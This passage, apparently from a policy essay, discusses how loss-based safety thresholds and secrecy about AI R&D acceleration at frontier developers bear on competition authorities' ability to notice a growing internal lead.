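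None of these measures deals directly with a lead that grows inside a company. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wants developers to use loss in shared safety standards. Each developer could promise not to pass a given loss level until it could monitor its models well enough. Such limits would also give rivals time to catch up, but might protect the leading companies from newcomers. Anthropic warns that developers could put more effort into reinforcement learning instead, or use the wait to find better training methods.

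Any such limit would need information that companies have reason to hide. Pachocki acknowledges that publishing the figures shows competitors where OpenAI stands. Most of the evidence that METR found most informative at Anthropic remains secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company's reason, which is that the details "could accelerate other AI developers". A competition authority would need confidential access to the same evidence to notice a growing lead before it appeared in products.
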